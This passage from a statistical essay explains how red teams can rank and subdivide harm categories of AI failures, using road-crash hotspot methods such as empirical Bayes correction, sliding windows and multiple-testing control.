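| Phishing | 8 of 20 | 40% | 24.8% | 47% | 2.1% |
| Weapons | 3 of 5 | 60% | 22.9% | 33% | 1.4% |

Each of the three comes first in at least one column, so a team has to know what it wants the ranking for before it chooses a criterion.

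### What each criterion is good for

| Criterion | Decision it suits |
|---|---|
| Observed count | How many failed responses people will have to read |
| Observed rate | How to describe what happened in this test |
| Corrected rate | Where the next attempt of the same kind is most likely to succeed |
| Excess over similar categories | Where to look for a cause peculiar to one category |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds a limit | Whether a category meets a release standard |
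| Severity-weighted harm | What to fix first |

Road engineers often rank sites by accident count, with some reason. Chen, Wang and Kekoa, in *How to select the appropriate safety measurement to identify a hotspot*, compared accident counts with accident rates on real and simulated data and found that counts identified hotspots much better. The result doesn't carry over to red-teaming. A busy junction with many accidents hurts many people, but a category can have the most failures simply because the team chose to test it most. The closest equivalent to an accident count would be the corrected failure rate multiplied by how often users make that kind of request.

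The excess is the corrected figure minus a model's prediction for similar cases. Washington and Cheng (2005), in *High Risk Crash Analysis*, a report for Arizona's transport department, give the example of a two-kilometre rural road that had 10 crashes in a year. Their model predicts 4.3 crashes for such a road and the corrected count is 6.6, so the excess is 2.3. They trace the idea to an early-1980s argument that ranking by totals mostly finds busy sites, where engineers may have little left to improve.

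Suppose a model fails on about 35% of harmful requests in some language. A fraud category in that language with a corrected rate of 36% has an excess of only about 1 point, and the remedy is probably better safety training for the language as a whole. An English category with a corrected rate of 18%, where similar categories average 10%, fails half as often but has an excess of 8 points, so it is the better place to look for a specific fault. If the team uses one average for all categories, ranking by excess gives the same order as ranking by corrected rate.

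A team with a release standard needs to know the probability that a category's true rate exceeds the limit. Washington and Cheng describe the same approach for roads, where engineers set an acceptable number of accidents and flag a site if the probability of exceeding it is high enough. The ranking can depend on the limit. At a limit of 25%, defamation ranks first, because its 200 prompts leave little doubt that its rate is above average. At 35% it drops to last, because the same 200 prompts nearly rule out a rate that high, whereas the team has too little data on phishing to rule one out. *A new method to conduct hot spot identification* combines the corrected count and the excess with confidence levels of this kind, and reports better results than the comparison methods on four classes of Arizona road.

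None of these criteria accounts for severity, so a rude joke counts the same as instructions for a weapon. Road engineers have long weighted crashes by severity. Washington and Cheng cite a 1975 recommendation to count a fatal or serious injury crash as 9.5 crashes with only property damage, and a lighter injury crash as 3.5. The Czech rule, which has no weights, flags a road segment with three injury crashes in one year, or three of the same type in three years. Valentová, Ambros and Janoška (2014) point out in *A comparative analysis of identification of hazardous locations* that this rule could flag a segment with one slight-injury crash a year for three years, yet pass over a segment with two slight injuries, two serious injuries and two deaths in the same time. The rule can miss the second segment if its crashes differ in type and fall in different years.

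Weighting failures by severity makes chance affect the ranking more, because severe failures are usually rare. With a weight of 9.5, two severe failures in 50 prompts count for 19, more than 17 minor failures. But a category with a true severe-failure rate of 2% will produce two or more in 50 prompts about a quarter of the time, and none more than a third of the time. Correcting the rate of severe failures separately, with its own prior, and then applying the weight is safer. In Flanders, severe crashes regressed far more than injury crashes in general, so a single correction for both would be wrong.

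### False alarms and missed hotspots

If the team flags more categories, it misses fewer whose true rate is high (false negatives) but flags more whose true rate is ordinary (false positives).

In the 20-category example, suppose the team flags the four categories with the highest observed rates. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, the team will catch on average just over two of the four truly worst categories. It will miss the rest, just under two, and flag the same number of false positives. With 200 prompts per category instead of 50, it would catch nearly three.

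Nobody knows the true crash rate of a real road, so Washington and Cheng tested ranking methods on simulated ones. They fitted six distributions to crash counts from junctions in six Arizona counties, drew 1,000 sites with known true rates from each, and simulated 30 years of crashes at every site. They then compared simple ranking by crash count with empirical Bayes. The table shows the percentage of flagged sites that were false positives when hotspots were the 10% of sites with the highest true crash rates. Both methods flagged as many sites as there were hotspots, so every false positive meant a missed hotspot.

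| Spread of true rates and shape of their distribution | Simple ranking, 1 year | Empirical Bayes, 1 year | Simple ranking, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, exponential | 32 | 22 | 21 |
| Narrow, linear | 40 | 26 | 25 |
| Narrow, S-shaped | 59 | 48 | 44 |
| Wide, exponential | 19 | 10 | 12 |
| Wide, linear | 23 | 14 | 15 |
| Wide, S-shaped | 25 | 16 | 18 |

Washington and Cheng conclude that empirical Bayes is clearly better, but their comparison gave it much more information about every site than simple ranking had. They shrank each site's estimate towards the average of its own record in the other simulated years, rather than towards the average of similar sites. If they had used one common average, both methods would have put the sites in the same order and made the same mistakes, as in the 20-category example. The last column supports this reading, since simple ranking with three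 years of crashes does about as well as empirical Bayes with nominally one.

So the simulation mainly shows the value of knowing more about each site. On real roads, a good prediction model can provide some of that knowledge from traffic and road design. A red team can expect a similar gain only if it has useful information about a category besides its failures, such as how the AI model did on related categories or in earlier tests.

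The third method flagged any site whose count was a set number of standard deviations above the average. It did badly where true rates differed little. In the narrow, S-shaped case, it produced more than seven false positives for each site that truly exceeded the limit. A red team that flags every category two standard deviations above average runs the same risk, because with few prompts most of that standard deviation comes from chance.

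### Consistency from one period to the next

With real data, researchers usually check whether a method picks the same sites in two periods, and whether the sites it picks go on to have many crashes. Washington and Cheng ranked nearly 3,000 Arizona road sections using crashes from 2000, then looked at crashes from 2001 and 2002. The results for the top 10% were as follows.

| Ranking by | Later crashes on the flagged sections | Share flagged again in the later period |
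|---|---|---|
| Observed count | 9,611 | 50% |
| Observed rate per vehicle | 7,556 | 44% |
| Corrected count | 9,603 | 56% |
| Excess over similar sections | 8,450 | 47% |

The corrected count gave the most stable list, but the sections it picked had almost the same number of later crashes as those picked by the raw count (about 1% more for the top 5%). The improvement was therefore much smaller on real roads than in the simulation.

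Valentová and colleagues found a similar gain in stability on rural roads in South Moravia. They divided the network into 3,764 segments, most of them 250 metres long, and listed the 42 worst for each of three periods: 2007–2009, 2008–2010 and 2009–2011. With empirical Bayes, 21 segments (50%) appeared on all three lists, compared with 15 (36%) with recorded crashes. All three periods include 2009, so either method would have repeated some segments automatically, which makes the difference between the methods more informative than either percentage.

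A newer test, *Comparative Evaluation of Crash Hotspot Identification Methods* (Khattak, De Backer and colleagues, 2024), compares the corrected count with the excess. It used six years of police records for 2,467 street segments in Antwerp, split into three two-year periods. Prediction models were fitted to three-quarters of the segments, and the remaining quarter were ranked. With the better-fitting of the two models, the top 10% by corrected count had on average 520 crashes in each later period, against 477 for the top 10% by excess. Of roughly 62 flagged segments, an average of 49 stayed on the list when ranked by corrected count and 36 when ranked by excess. Ranking by excess did better in some comparisons. With the other model, for example, the 2.5% of segments with the greatest excess of injury crashes had more later crashes than the top 2.5% by corrected count (82 against 64).

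These tests favour the corrected count partly because of how they work. The corrected count includes a prediction based on traffic, length and lane width, which hardly change from year to year, so some of its stability is automatic, whereas the excess leaves that prediction out. The corrected count is also designed to find high totals, so it should do better when success is measured by a high total. This doesn't make the excess a worse guide to sites with an unusual local fault.

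A list can also be stable but wrong. For example, alphabetical order would put the same categories on top every time. A more useful check for a red team is to choose categories using one set of prompts, then measure how often the model fails on fresh prompts from those categories.

### Testing many patterns at once

The largest difference that luck alone will produce grows with the number of categories a team examines. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) present JANUS, a procedure for checking apparent patterns in a model's errors before anyone reports them. They tried it on Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5, using ordinary questions instead of attacks.

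JANUS starts from a fixed list of yes/no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it calculates the difference in error rates between the questions that have it and those that don't, at first using only about half of the questions, the discovery set. To find out how large a difference chance can produce, it creates decoy properties by shuffling the yes/no labels among those questions, which keeps the group sizes but breaks any link with the errors.

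JANUS then looks for a threshold that many real properties pass but few decoys do. For each possible threshold it calculates

**estimated share of false patterns = number of real properties × share of decoys that pass ÷ number of real properties that pass**

and takes the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%. With 10 real properties and 200 decoys, for example, six real properties can pass together only if no more than 12 decoys do. JANUS recalculates the difference for each surviving property on the remaining questions, the holdout set. It confirms the pattern if both groups contain enough questions, the same group still has the higher error rate, and the difference is at least 10 percentage points.

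In a controlled audit, the model had to find a code in a set of linked tables. The researchers made some of the 160 questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one to get from a project to its code. The model answered 102 correctly, with an error rate of 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five involved the longer chain of lookups, alone or together with another property, so they amount to one finding. The sixth was a lower error rate when the rows the model needed were near the ends of the tables (22.5%, compared with 50%).

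JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks. One audit used seven properties and 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require facts from several paragraphs. The other used 41 properties and 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. By comparison, SliceLine, a program that searches for groups of questions with high error rates, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% in MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%, and 85% to 93% in LongBench, where the overall rate was 51%. A team that looked only at those groups might well have spent time trying to explain them.

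A separate analysis of LongBench, with its own split of the questions, shows how far a selected difference can fall. Of 34 properties, 20 had a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one of these passed an ordinary significance test. That property was a high density of names and similar phrases. Questions with it had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the holdout set. For a single property, the probability of a difference as large as the original one arising by chance is about 0.008. Across 34 properties, about 0.28 such results would be expected by chance, so the original gap was weak evidence. Repantis and colleagues say that the fall is consistent with selection having exaggerated the difference, but does not prove that the true difference is zero.

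The decoys themselves offered no advantage over the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual correction for testing many patterns. With the same holdout check and the tolerated average share of false findings, *q*, set at 10%, the procedure confirmed the same six patterns in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. It sorts the *p*-values, each the probability that chance alone would give a difference at least as large as the one observed, from smallest to largest. It then finds the last one no greater than *q* × its position ÷ the number of patterns and accepts all patterns up to that point.

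Benjamini–Hochberg also raised fewer false alarms than JANUS. When the researchers shuffled the LongBench errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of 50,000 trials, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's rate to about 3.7%. A red team can therefore use the standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, and keep the holdout set.

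Both checks can miss real differences. In simulations with one true pattern and the sample sizes of the controlled audit, JANUS confirmed a difference of 5 points 0.9% of the time, 10 points 3.3% of the time and 15 points 8.7% of the time. With the LongBench settings, the figures were 0.4%, 1.5% and 3.8%. To find the pattern 80% of the time, JANUS needed a true difference of about 36 or 37 points with the audit's sample sizes and 46 or 47 with the LongBench settings. The public benchmarks could therefore contain sizeable real patterns despite the empty results.

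The 20-category example has the same difficulty. If every category had a true rate of 20%, the chance of 17 or more failures in 50 would be about 0.014. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% requires 0.005 or less to flag the worst of 20 categories alone, and it flags none of the 20 here, even though their true rates differ with a standard deviation of 5 points. A team should wait for stronger evidence before publishing a claim about one category. It can still use the corrected rates to decide where to look next, because it has to choose something and the category with 17 failures is the best available choice.

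### Small categories with severe failures

The main objection to ranking by corrected rates is that shrinkage can hide a severe problem in a small category. After correction, the weapons category, with three failures in five, ranks below one with 14 in 50. If the true failure rate for weapons is 60%, ranking it lower produces a false negative, which Washington and Cheng consider worse than a false positive in road safety.

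Ranking categories by an upper bound, the highest true rate that remains plausible, barely helps if the bound is calculated from the corrected distribution. The top of the 95% range is 33.5% for weapons, 33.2% for defamation and 34.6% for phishing. Weapons moves ahead of defamation, but a true rate of 60% still looks impossible because the prior was fitted to ordinary categories.

Ranking by an upper bound calculated from each category's own results does put weapons first, at 95%, compared with 37% for defamation. But it also favours categories the team knows almost nothing about. A category with no failures in five prompts has an upper bound of 52%, so it too ranks above defamation. If the team had 100 such categories, it would flag all of them, and running ten more prompts in each would take 1,000 prompts, as many as the original test.

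The team could require at least three failures in five prompts before flagging a category. A category with a true failure rate of 20% would meet that threshold about 6% of the time, so 100 such categories would produce about six false alarms. Testing each flagged category on 20 fresh prompts would usually distinguish false alarms from real problems, since a 20% category should have about four failures and a 60% category about 12. But the rule would miss nearly a third of categories with a true rate of 60%, because they would have two or fewer failures in the first five prompts.

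Ranking by expected harm accounts for severity directly. If a weapons failure is ten times as harmful as a defamation failure, the expected harm per attempt is 0.229 × 10, or about 2.3, for weapons and 0.28 for defamation. Weapons ranks first even though shrinkage has probably reduced its rate too much. But the test results then have little influence on the ranking. Even with no weapons failures in five attempts, the corrected rate would be 18.5% and the expected harm about 1.9, still far above defamation. The order depends almost entirely on the severity weights, so people who disagree about the weights will disagree about the ranking.

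A reasonable compromise is to use the cautious bound only for categories where a single failure could do serious harm, and corrected rates for the rest. This limits the extra testing to a short list of categories that the team can choose before it sees any results.

For the most serious harms, a team may not need to estimate the failure rate before acting. Shrinkage changes the estimate of how often a model fails, but it doesn't cast doubt on a failure that someone has read and confirmed. If one of the three weapons responses contains usable instructions, the developers have a reason to fix the problem whether the true rate is 60% or 6%. A person should read the response first, because automated graders sometimes count refusals as failures.

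## How the division into categories changes the answer

The weapons category, with three failures in five prompts, was hard to judge because the team had drawn its boundary in a way that left it so small. If the team had put those five prompts into a broad category of dangerous instructions, its table would not have shown a 60% rate. Choices like this affect every ranking, and they can make a category look bad by chance or hide a real weakness.

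### Groups that are too small or too broad

Suppose a model fails on 20% of prompts of every kind, so no category is truly worse than any other. A team runs 1,000 prompts once each and divides the results in three ways. The table shows what the team should expect from each.

| Division | Groups failing 50% or more | Groups with no failures | Typical highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 groups of 50 | 0 | 0 | 31% |
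| 100 groups of 10 | 3 | 11 | 50% or 60% |
| 200 groups of 5 | 12 | 66 | 80% |

All three rows describe the same 200 or so failures. A group of ten has a 3.3% chance of five or more failures and a 10.7% chance of none, so among 100 groups, about three will look alarming and about eleven will look perfect. Applying empirical Bayes to all the groups at once brings nearly every corrected rate close to 20%.

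Dividing categories further can make the ranking worse even when the categories really differ. The 20 categories of 50 prompts used in earlier examples had a reliability of 0.44, and their true rates had a standard deviation of 5 points. If the team splits each category into five groups of ten, the noise variance rises about fivefold, so reliability stays at 0.44 only if the true rates of the small groups have a standard deviation of about 11 points. A split by language might produce that much variation if the model's safety training covered some languages badly, but a split by the length of the victim's name would only add noise.

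Broad categories, by contrast, can hide a real weakness. Suppose that 10 of the 50 fraud prompts ask for forged invoices, and that the model fails 80% of the time on those and 5% of the time on the other 40. The team should expect eight failures from the first group and two from the second, which gives the category a 20% failure rate. That matches the average across categories, so shrinkage leaves it unchanged. Running more prompts in the same mixture would make the 20% figure more precise but would not reveal the problem with forged invoices.

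If the team had made forged invoices a separate group from the start, it would have seen the weakness at once. A group of ten with a true failure rate of 20% has less than one chance in 10,000 of eight or more failures, so even among 100 such groups, a result that extreme would rarely occur by chance. Small groups are therefore large enough to detect a severe, concentrated weakness, although they are nearly useless for distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 20%.

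### Boundaries drawn around the failures

A team often notices something like the forged invoices only when it reads the failures, and then creates a new category for them. The failure rate of that category isn't a fair measurement, because the team defined the category after seeing which prompts failed. In any category where ten of 50 prompts failed, those ten have a 100% failure rate by definition, and with some ingenuity a person can usually find a description that fits most of them.

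Road engineers face a milder version of this problem, because a road has no natural divisions between junctions. The simplest solution is to cut the road into fixed segments before counting crashes. A guide to pedestrian safety from the Federal Highway Administration (2018) describes two more flexible methods. With a sliding window, an engineer moves a stretch of fixed length, perhaps half a mile, along the road a tenth of a mile at a time and counts the crashes at each position. With peak searching, the engineer starts with separate windows of a tenth of a mile and checks whether any gives a precise enough estimate. If none does, the engineer widens the windows to two tenths, and so on up to the whole segment.

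Both methods can find a cluster that a fixed boundary would have cut in half, but they are also more likely to find clusters that are due to chance. Suppose a team arranges 50 prompts in a line, with similar ones next to each other, and the true failure rate is 20% throughout. The chance that a particular group of ten has at least five failures is 3.3%. If the team cuts the line into five fixed groups, the chance that at least one of them has five or more failures is about 15%. If it slides a window of ten along the line one prompt at a time, the chance rises to about 33%, by a standard approximation. Across 20 such categories, the team should expect six or seven to contain a stretch where the model failed at least half the time. The model would fail on only about 20% of new prompts from any of those stretches.

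The precision rule in peak searching gives less protection than it seems to. Engineers usually measure precision by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate. If a red team accepts any group where this ratio is at most 0.5, a group with an observed failure rate of 20% needs 16 prompts to qualify. But a group with an observed rate of 50% needs only four, so two unlucky failures in four prompts would qualify it. A team that wants such a rule should base it on the average failure rate or on a minimum number of prompts.

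### What segment length did to road rankings

Virginia's transport department used to rank road segments taken directly from its inventory database, where some are only a thousandth of a mile long. Cho and Lan (2023), in *A Pilot Application of the Sliding Window Screening Method on Virginia Roadways*, redrew the segments in one district by joining neighbouring pieces with the same traffic and road type. This turned 5,039 segments into 674 and raised their average length from 0.2 miles to 1.5. The number of segments with no crashes in five years fell from 2,900 (58%) to 121 (18%). The two divisions covered almost the same roads, so most of the crash-free segments in the old one had no crashes because they were so short.

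Cho and Lan then slid windows of five different lengths along the new segments and scored each segment by its worst window, using the excess over the crash count predicted for that type of road. The table shows how two Interstate 95 segments ranked among the district's 71 interstate segments, based on crashes from 2016.

| Window length in miles | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
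| Segment with crashes in one spot | 5 | 9 | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| Segment with crashes spread along it | 17 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Half of the 20 crashes on the first segment happened within a tenth of a mile. A short window captures that spot, while a longer one averages it with its quieter surroundings. The other segment had 37 crashes over 1.8 miles but never more than five in any tenth of a mile, so it stands out only when the window is long enough to include many of them. Neither ranking is wrong, since an engineer needs the short window when planning to rebuild one bend and the long one when planning to lower the speed limit for two miles.

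The shortest units also gave the least stable rankings. Cho and Lan ranked all 10,655 tenth-of-a-mile units separately for each year from 2016 to 2020. One unit on US Route 1 came 2nd, 6th, 15th, 162nd and 8,633rd. But another, on State Route 3, came 1st, 1st, 1st, 21st and 5th, while the units on either side of it usually ranked far lower. The fine division produced many false alarms and at least one convincing hotspot, and distinguishing them required data from later years. Among the longer segments, changing the window length generally moved the ranks less than changing the year did.

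Scoring a segment by its worst window also inflates the scores. Cho and Lan suggest that this rule may partly explain why 54% of the segments had more crashes than predicted. In principle the rule should favour long segments, which contain more windows, but they found only weak correlations between length and rank. A red team that scores each category by its worst subgroup should expect a bias towards categories with many subgroups, and can check for it by correlating the number of subgroups with rank.

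Shabani, Ayoubinejad and Baradaran Rahmanian (2024), in *Identification of Road Black Spots Based on the Sliding Window Optimization*, tried to set the window length from the crash data. They studied 862 injury and fatal crashes over three years on a 194-kilometre highway in Iran. They grouped nearby crashes, used the cluster lengths as possible window lengths, and chose one for each segment. Any place with at least three crashes in three years became a candidate blackspot. The fitted windows produced 122 candidates, compared with 130, 120 and 100 for fixed windows of 300, 500 and 1,000 metres.

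The fitted candidates had 17.9 crashes per kilometre, against 14.8 for the 300-metre windows, which Shabani and colleagues count as an improvement. But they measured each fitted candidate from its first crash to its last and each fixed one by its full window, which automatically raises the density of the fitted candidates. They also chose and tested the windows on the same crashes, when testing on later crashes would have been fairer.

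Meeting the threshold is weak evidence. If the same 862 crashes had fallen at random along the highway, nearly 100 of its 647 segments of 300 metres would have had three or more, and letting the window start at any crash would have produced even more such places. Shabani and colleagues acknowledge that their candidates need further statistical checks.

A small comparison from Montana shows another way the method of division can decide the result. In *Establishing a Scientific Approach for Identifying Hotspots in Montana*, Azam, Bhargava and Armstrong searched 95 miles of one highway for hotspots. The hotspots found with a sliding window contained 803 crashes, and those found with peak searching contained 628. They prefer the sliding window because it captured more crashes, but it also flagged more road and had fewer crashes per mile of hotspot. A red team can likewise capture more failures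 just by drawing larger categories.

The length of a road section also affects the empirical Bayes correction. Souleyrette, Haas and Maze (2007), in *Validation and implication of segmentation on Empirical Bayes for highway safety studies*, divided Iowa's roads into short, medium and long uniform sections, averaging roughly a quarter of a mile, 2.5 miles and 5 miles. They picked three freeway sections of each length that had many crashes in 2004, corrected the 2004 counts, and compared the corrected counts with five-year averages.

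| Sections | Crashes in 2004, three sections together | Corrected count | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 21 | 18.0 | 12.2 |
| Medium | 65 | 40.7 | 45.0 |
| Long | 86 | 64.4 | 62.0 |

The correction covered about a third of the gap between the bad year and the average for short sections, about 90% for long ones, and slightly more than the whole gap for medium ones. Souleyrette and colleagues explain that their prediction model fitted short sections poorly, so the formula gave little weight to the prediction and left the noisy counts almost unchanged. Nine hand-picked sections are too few to confirm this, and the five-year averages include 2004 itself. But the explanation is plausible, and it could also apply to red-teaming. If a team divided its prompts so finely that it couldn't predict a group's failure rate from other data, shrinkage would help less.

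### How the reference group changes a corrected rate

Two of the nine Iowa rows describe the same 0.65-mile section, which had 26 crashes in 2004 and belonged to both the medium and the long set. Only the reference group differed between the two calculations. The section's corrected count was 13.3 when the researchers compared it with medium freeway sections and 14.4 when they compared it with long ones. Its five-year average was 15.0.

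The difference can be much larger in red-teaming, where a prompt belongs to several natural groups. Suppose a model fails on 9 of 30 fraud prompts in Swahili, and each possible reference group counts as much as 63 extra prompts, as in the earlier examples.

| Reference group | Average failure rate of the group | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud prompts in other languages | 12% | 17.8% |
| All categories | 20% | 23.2% |
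| Other Swahili prompts | 35% | 33.4% |

Depending on the reference group, an observed rate of 30% can therefore be corrected to almost anything from below average to far above it. The team should choose the group based on what it believes causes the failures. If the model's weakness lies mostly in the language, other Swahili prompts are the best guide to how it will behave on Swahili fraud prompts. If the team doesn't know the cause, it can set aside part of the results, correct the rest with each reference group, and see which version best predicts the part it set aside. A regression that includes both language and type of harm avoids having to choose between them.

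A narrow reference group is more relevant but contains fewer categories, so the team will estimate its average and spread less accurately. A broad group can hide what is unusual about a category. The Federal Highway Administration gives the example of three-way junctions, which normally have fewer turning crashes than four-way junctions. If an engineer compares a three-way junction with four-way ones, an abnormal number of turning crashes may look ordinary. The team should choose the reference group before it sees the corrected rates, because otherwise it can raise or lower an awkward result by changing the group.

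### Harm lists, clusters and tools that search for failures

Red teams usually start from a published list of harms. These lists differ in how many categories they contain, which largely determines how noisy each category's failure rate will be. With 1,000 prompts, a list of 12 harms gives about 83 prompts per category, while a list of 300 gives three or four. Even for the same model, the highest failure rate on the longer list will almost certainly exceed the highest on the shorter one, so "worst category" figures from developers who use different lists are not comparable.

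A list of harms may also divide prompts by something that hardly affects the failures. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) gives an example from ordinary conversations rather than attacks. Its 363 difficult conversations covered 11 skills, such as keeping to a format or correcting an error, and seven levels of length. Saban grouped the conversations by which of five language models failed on them, without using skill or length. The largest of the six clusters had 162 conversations, mostly from the longest level, and all five models failed on them regardless of skill. A table by skill would have spread this weakness over many rows.

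Clustering by computer avoids the assumptions in a human list but requires other choices. In the main experiment, Saban took 1,253 benchmark questions that at least one leading model had answered wrongly and described each by its text and by which of 18 models had failed on it. Changing the weight given to the text changed the number of clusters considerably.

| Weight on text (0 = failures only, 1 = text only) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
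|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 16 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| Questions left outside every cluster | 20% | 3% | 24% | 26% | 16% | 45% |

More than half of the results were missing because some models had not attempted every benchmark. Different ways of filling those gaps gave between 10 and 25 clusters. Saban chose the version with 25, although several others scored higher on the usual measure of how well separated clusters are. The clusters hardly changed when Saban resampled the questions, but that check kept the settings fixed, and the settings matter most here.

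Saban's results also show how circular a division becomes when it uses the failures of the model being tested. Saban tried to rank a model's clusters by weakness after testing it on only a few questions, and measured success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With ten questions, tau was 0.94 when the tested model's own results had helped to form the clusters, but only 0.33 when they had not. Grouping questions by a model's failures puts those failures together, so a few questions then seem to reveal a clear pattern.

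With 50 questions, the clusters built without the tested model did much better than questions picked at random (0.81 versus 0.34), so the weaknesses of earlier models carried over to some extent. A useful compromise for a red team is to form clusters from the failures of previous models and keep them fixed when testing a new one. The clusters may fit badly if the new model is much stronger, and Saban does not claim that they would carry over in that case.

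Some tools search directly for groups with many errors, called slices. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents one for image classifiers that first identify features a person can name, such as a bird's size or the background, and then use them to choose a label. The tool finds the features that contribute most to wrong labels and groups the misclassified images by those features. On a set of bird photographs with known weak spots, 83% of the images most typical of the matching slices belonged to those weak spots, compared with 62% for the best competing tool on the same classifier.

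Because CB-SLICE groups only the errors, every slice has an error rate of 100%, and the slices don't show how often the classifier fails on similar images. For example, the classifier correctly labelled about 80% of land birds photographed over water, although these were one of its known weak spots. The user also has to choose the number of slices. Konforti and colleagues suggest adding slices until the fit stops improving, which happens at about 5 to 10 slices on one set of digit images.

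They acknowledge that some slices reflect noise, and they rank slices by how consistent the errors are and how similar the images are. They then multiply each slice's score by 1 − *e*^(−*N*/*τ*), where *N* is the number of images in the slice and *τ* is a setting. If *τ* is 10, a slice of five images keeps 39% of its score and a slice of 30 keeps 95%. This stops tiny slices from filling the top of the list, but a large slice with consistent errors and similar images can still describe a kind of image on which the classifier does no worse than usual.

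*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this danger in an earlier experiment. The researchers showed 15 people 40 slices of photographs in which a classifier had often missed an object. Some slices came from two search tools, and the others were random samples of errors. The participants described where they thought the classifier did badly, and the researchers then measured its accuracy on new photographs that fitted each description.

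People were right more often with the tools' slices than with random errors. But a description that fitted most of the photographs in a slice was not significantly more likely to be right than one that fitted few, and different people often drew different conclusions from the same slice. A red team that sees a theme in its failures should likewise expect that the theme may be wrong even if it fits most of them, and that others may see a different one. The theme is a hypothesis, which the team can test only if it can state it clearly enough to write new prompts.

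Automatic labels don't remove this difficulty. In an earlier version with 15 clusters, Saban used a second language model to check whether sampled questions fitted their clusters' labels, and it rated 55% of them as fitting. The figure was 93% for clusters of arithmetic questions, so those labels could guide the writing of new questions. It was 30% for the parts of one large mixed cluster, and new questions written from those labels would probably test something else.

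### Ranking under several divisions

A team has to choose some division into categories, but it can check how much its conclusions depend on that choice. The following procedure takes little extra work, because most of it reuses existing test results.

1. Before looking at any failures, write down several divisions, such as type of harm, language and attack technique, with a coarse and a fine version of at least one. Each needs a rule by which another person could sort a new prompt.
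2. Correct and rank the groups separately within each division.
3. In the fine divisions, shrink each small group towards the larger group that contains it.
4. Report which flags hold up under which divisions, including those that appear only once.
5. Test the flagged groups on fresh prompts.

Shrinking a small group's failure rate towards its category's rate makes use of results from the most similar groups. Suppose the groups within a category typically differ by about 9 points, which gives the category's rate the weight of 20 extra prompts, and a group of ten prompts has four failures. If the other 40 prompts in its category had 18 failures, the category's corrected rate without this group is 29.7%, and the small group's is (0.297 × 20 + 4) ÷ 30, or 33%. If the other 40 had only four failures, the category's corrected rate is 16.1% and the group's is 24%. Leaving the group out of its category's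 rate avoids counting its failures twice. A full Bayesian model with several layers makes the same kind of correction more thoroughly.

The method also preserves much of the signal from a concentrated weakness. The forged invoices had eight failures in ten tests, and the rest of the category had two in forty. The method estimates a 36% failure rate for the forged invoices, which is well below the true 80% but high enough to put them near the top of most lists. The failure rate for the undivided category was an unremarkable 20%.

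Dividing the same prompts by both language and topic can help to locate a cause. If Swahili fraud prompts fail often, but no more often than other Swahili prompts, the team no longer has a reason to flag fraud once it accounts for language, and the engineers should work on Swahili. If they fail far more often than both other Swahili prompts and other fraud prompts, the problem probably lies in the combination of language and topic.

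Agreement between divisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because every division uses the same failures. If the model fails by chance on six forged-invoice prompts, those failures raise the rates for invoices, for fraud and for the prompts' language. Agreement between separate tests is more convincing. In Virginia, 21 of the 674 segments reached the top ten in at least one of five years, but only two did so every year.

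A flag that appears under only one division may still be real, since a narrow weakness can be hidden in every broader group. The team should therefore still test such a group with fresh prompts if its failure rate is extreme. To claim that a group is worse than average, the team has to correct for multiple testing across the groups in every division it tried. With 20 harms, 100 narrower harms and 15 languages, there are 135 groups to count.

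A team sometimes sees the most useful category boundary only after reading the failures. It can still use that boundary if it kept part of the results unread as a holdout set. If it has only a few dozen prompts, it will usually learn more by writing new ones.

### Predicting failure for each prompt

Another option is to replace fixed categories with a model that estimates the result for each prompt from its text. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for human preferences between language models, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to the paper, a stable ranking for questions about SQL, a database language, would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Since SQL makes up 0.6% of the questions, the site would have to collect about a million votes in total, and more for a narrower topic.

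One method trains language models on up to 1.5 million votes to score each of 130 competing models on any given prompt. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other. On 41,507 votes kept out of training, the predictions were far better than those from a single overall ranking. The method can also average its predictions over any set of prompts, so an analyst can change the categories later without collecting new votes.

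A similar model of safety failures could use data from similar prompts to estimate how often a rare kind of attack succeeds, without anyone having to define categories. But failures are often scarcer than preference data. A team with 1,000 prompts and 20 failures has far too little data to train such a model from scratch, although a company with millions of graded conversations might have enough.

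As with any prediction model, picking the prompts with the highest predicted failure rates would favour those whose rates the prediction model overestimates. The team still needs groups to decide what to repair, because engineers rarely fix one prompt at a time. The predictions can suggest where to draw those groups, and the team can then use fresh prompts to measure how often the AI under test fails in each one.

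## Dividing red-teaming effort among categories

Once a team has corrected its categories' failure rates for regression to the mean, how many of the next prompts each category should get depends on what the prompts are for. To collect many failures, perhaps as training data for a fix, the team should test where the model fails most. To report failure rates, it has to test every category, including the ones that look safe. To reduce harm, it should test where a result could change what the developers do, which depends on how severe the failures would be and how much the team already knows.

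Suppose the developers must act on any category whose true rate exceeds 25%. In the 20-category example, the category with 17 failures in 50 prompts has about a 60% chance of exceeding that limit, so more prompts could settle whether they must act. For the category with 3 failures, the chance is well under 1%, and more prompts would almost never change the decision. But if failures in that category could kill people, the limit should be far lower, and the team would have good reason to keep testing it.

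### What targeting gains

The five worst categories in the example had 73 failures in 250 prompts, or 29%, but their corrected rates average 24%. Moving 100 prompts from an even split to these five should therefore produce about 4 extra failures, rather than the 9 calculated from the observed rates. The table compares several ways to divide the next 1,000 prompts.

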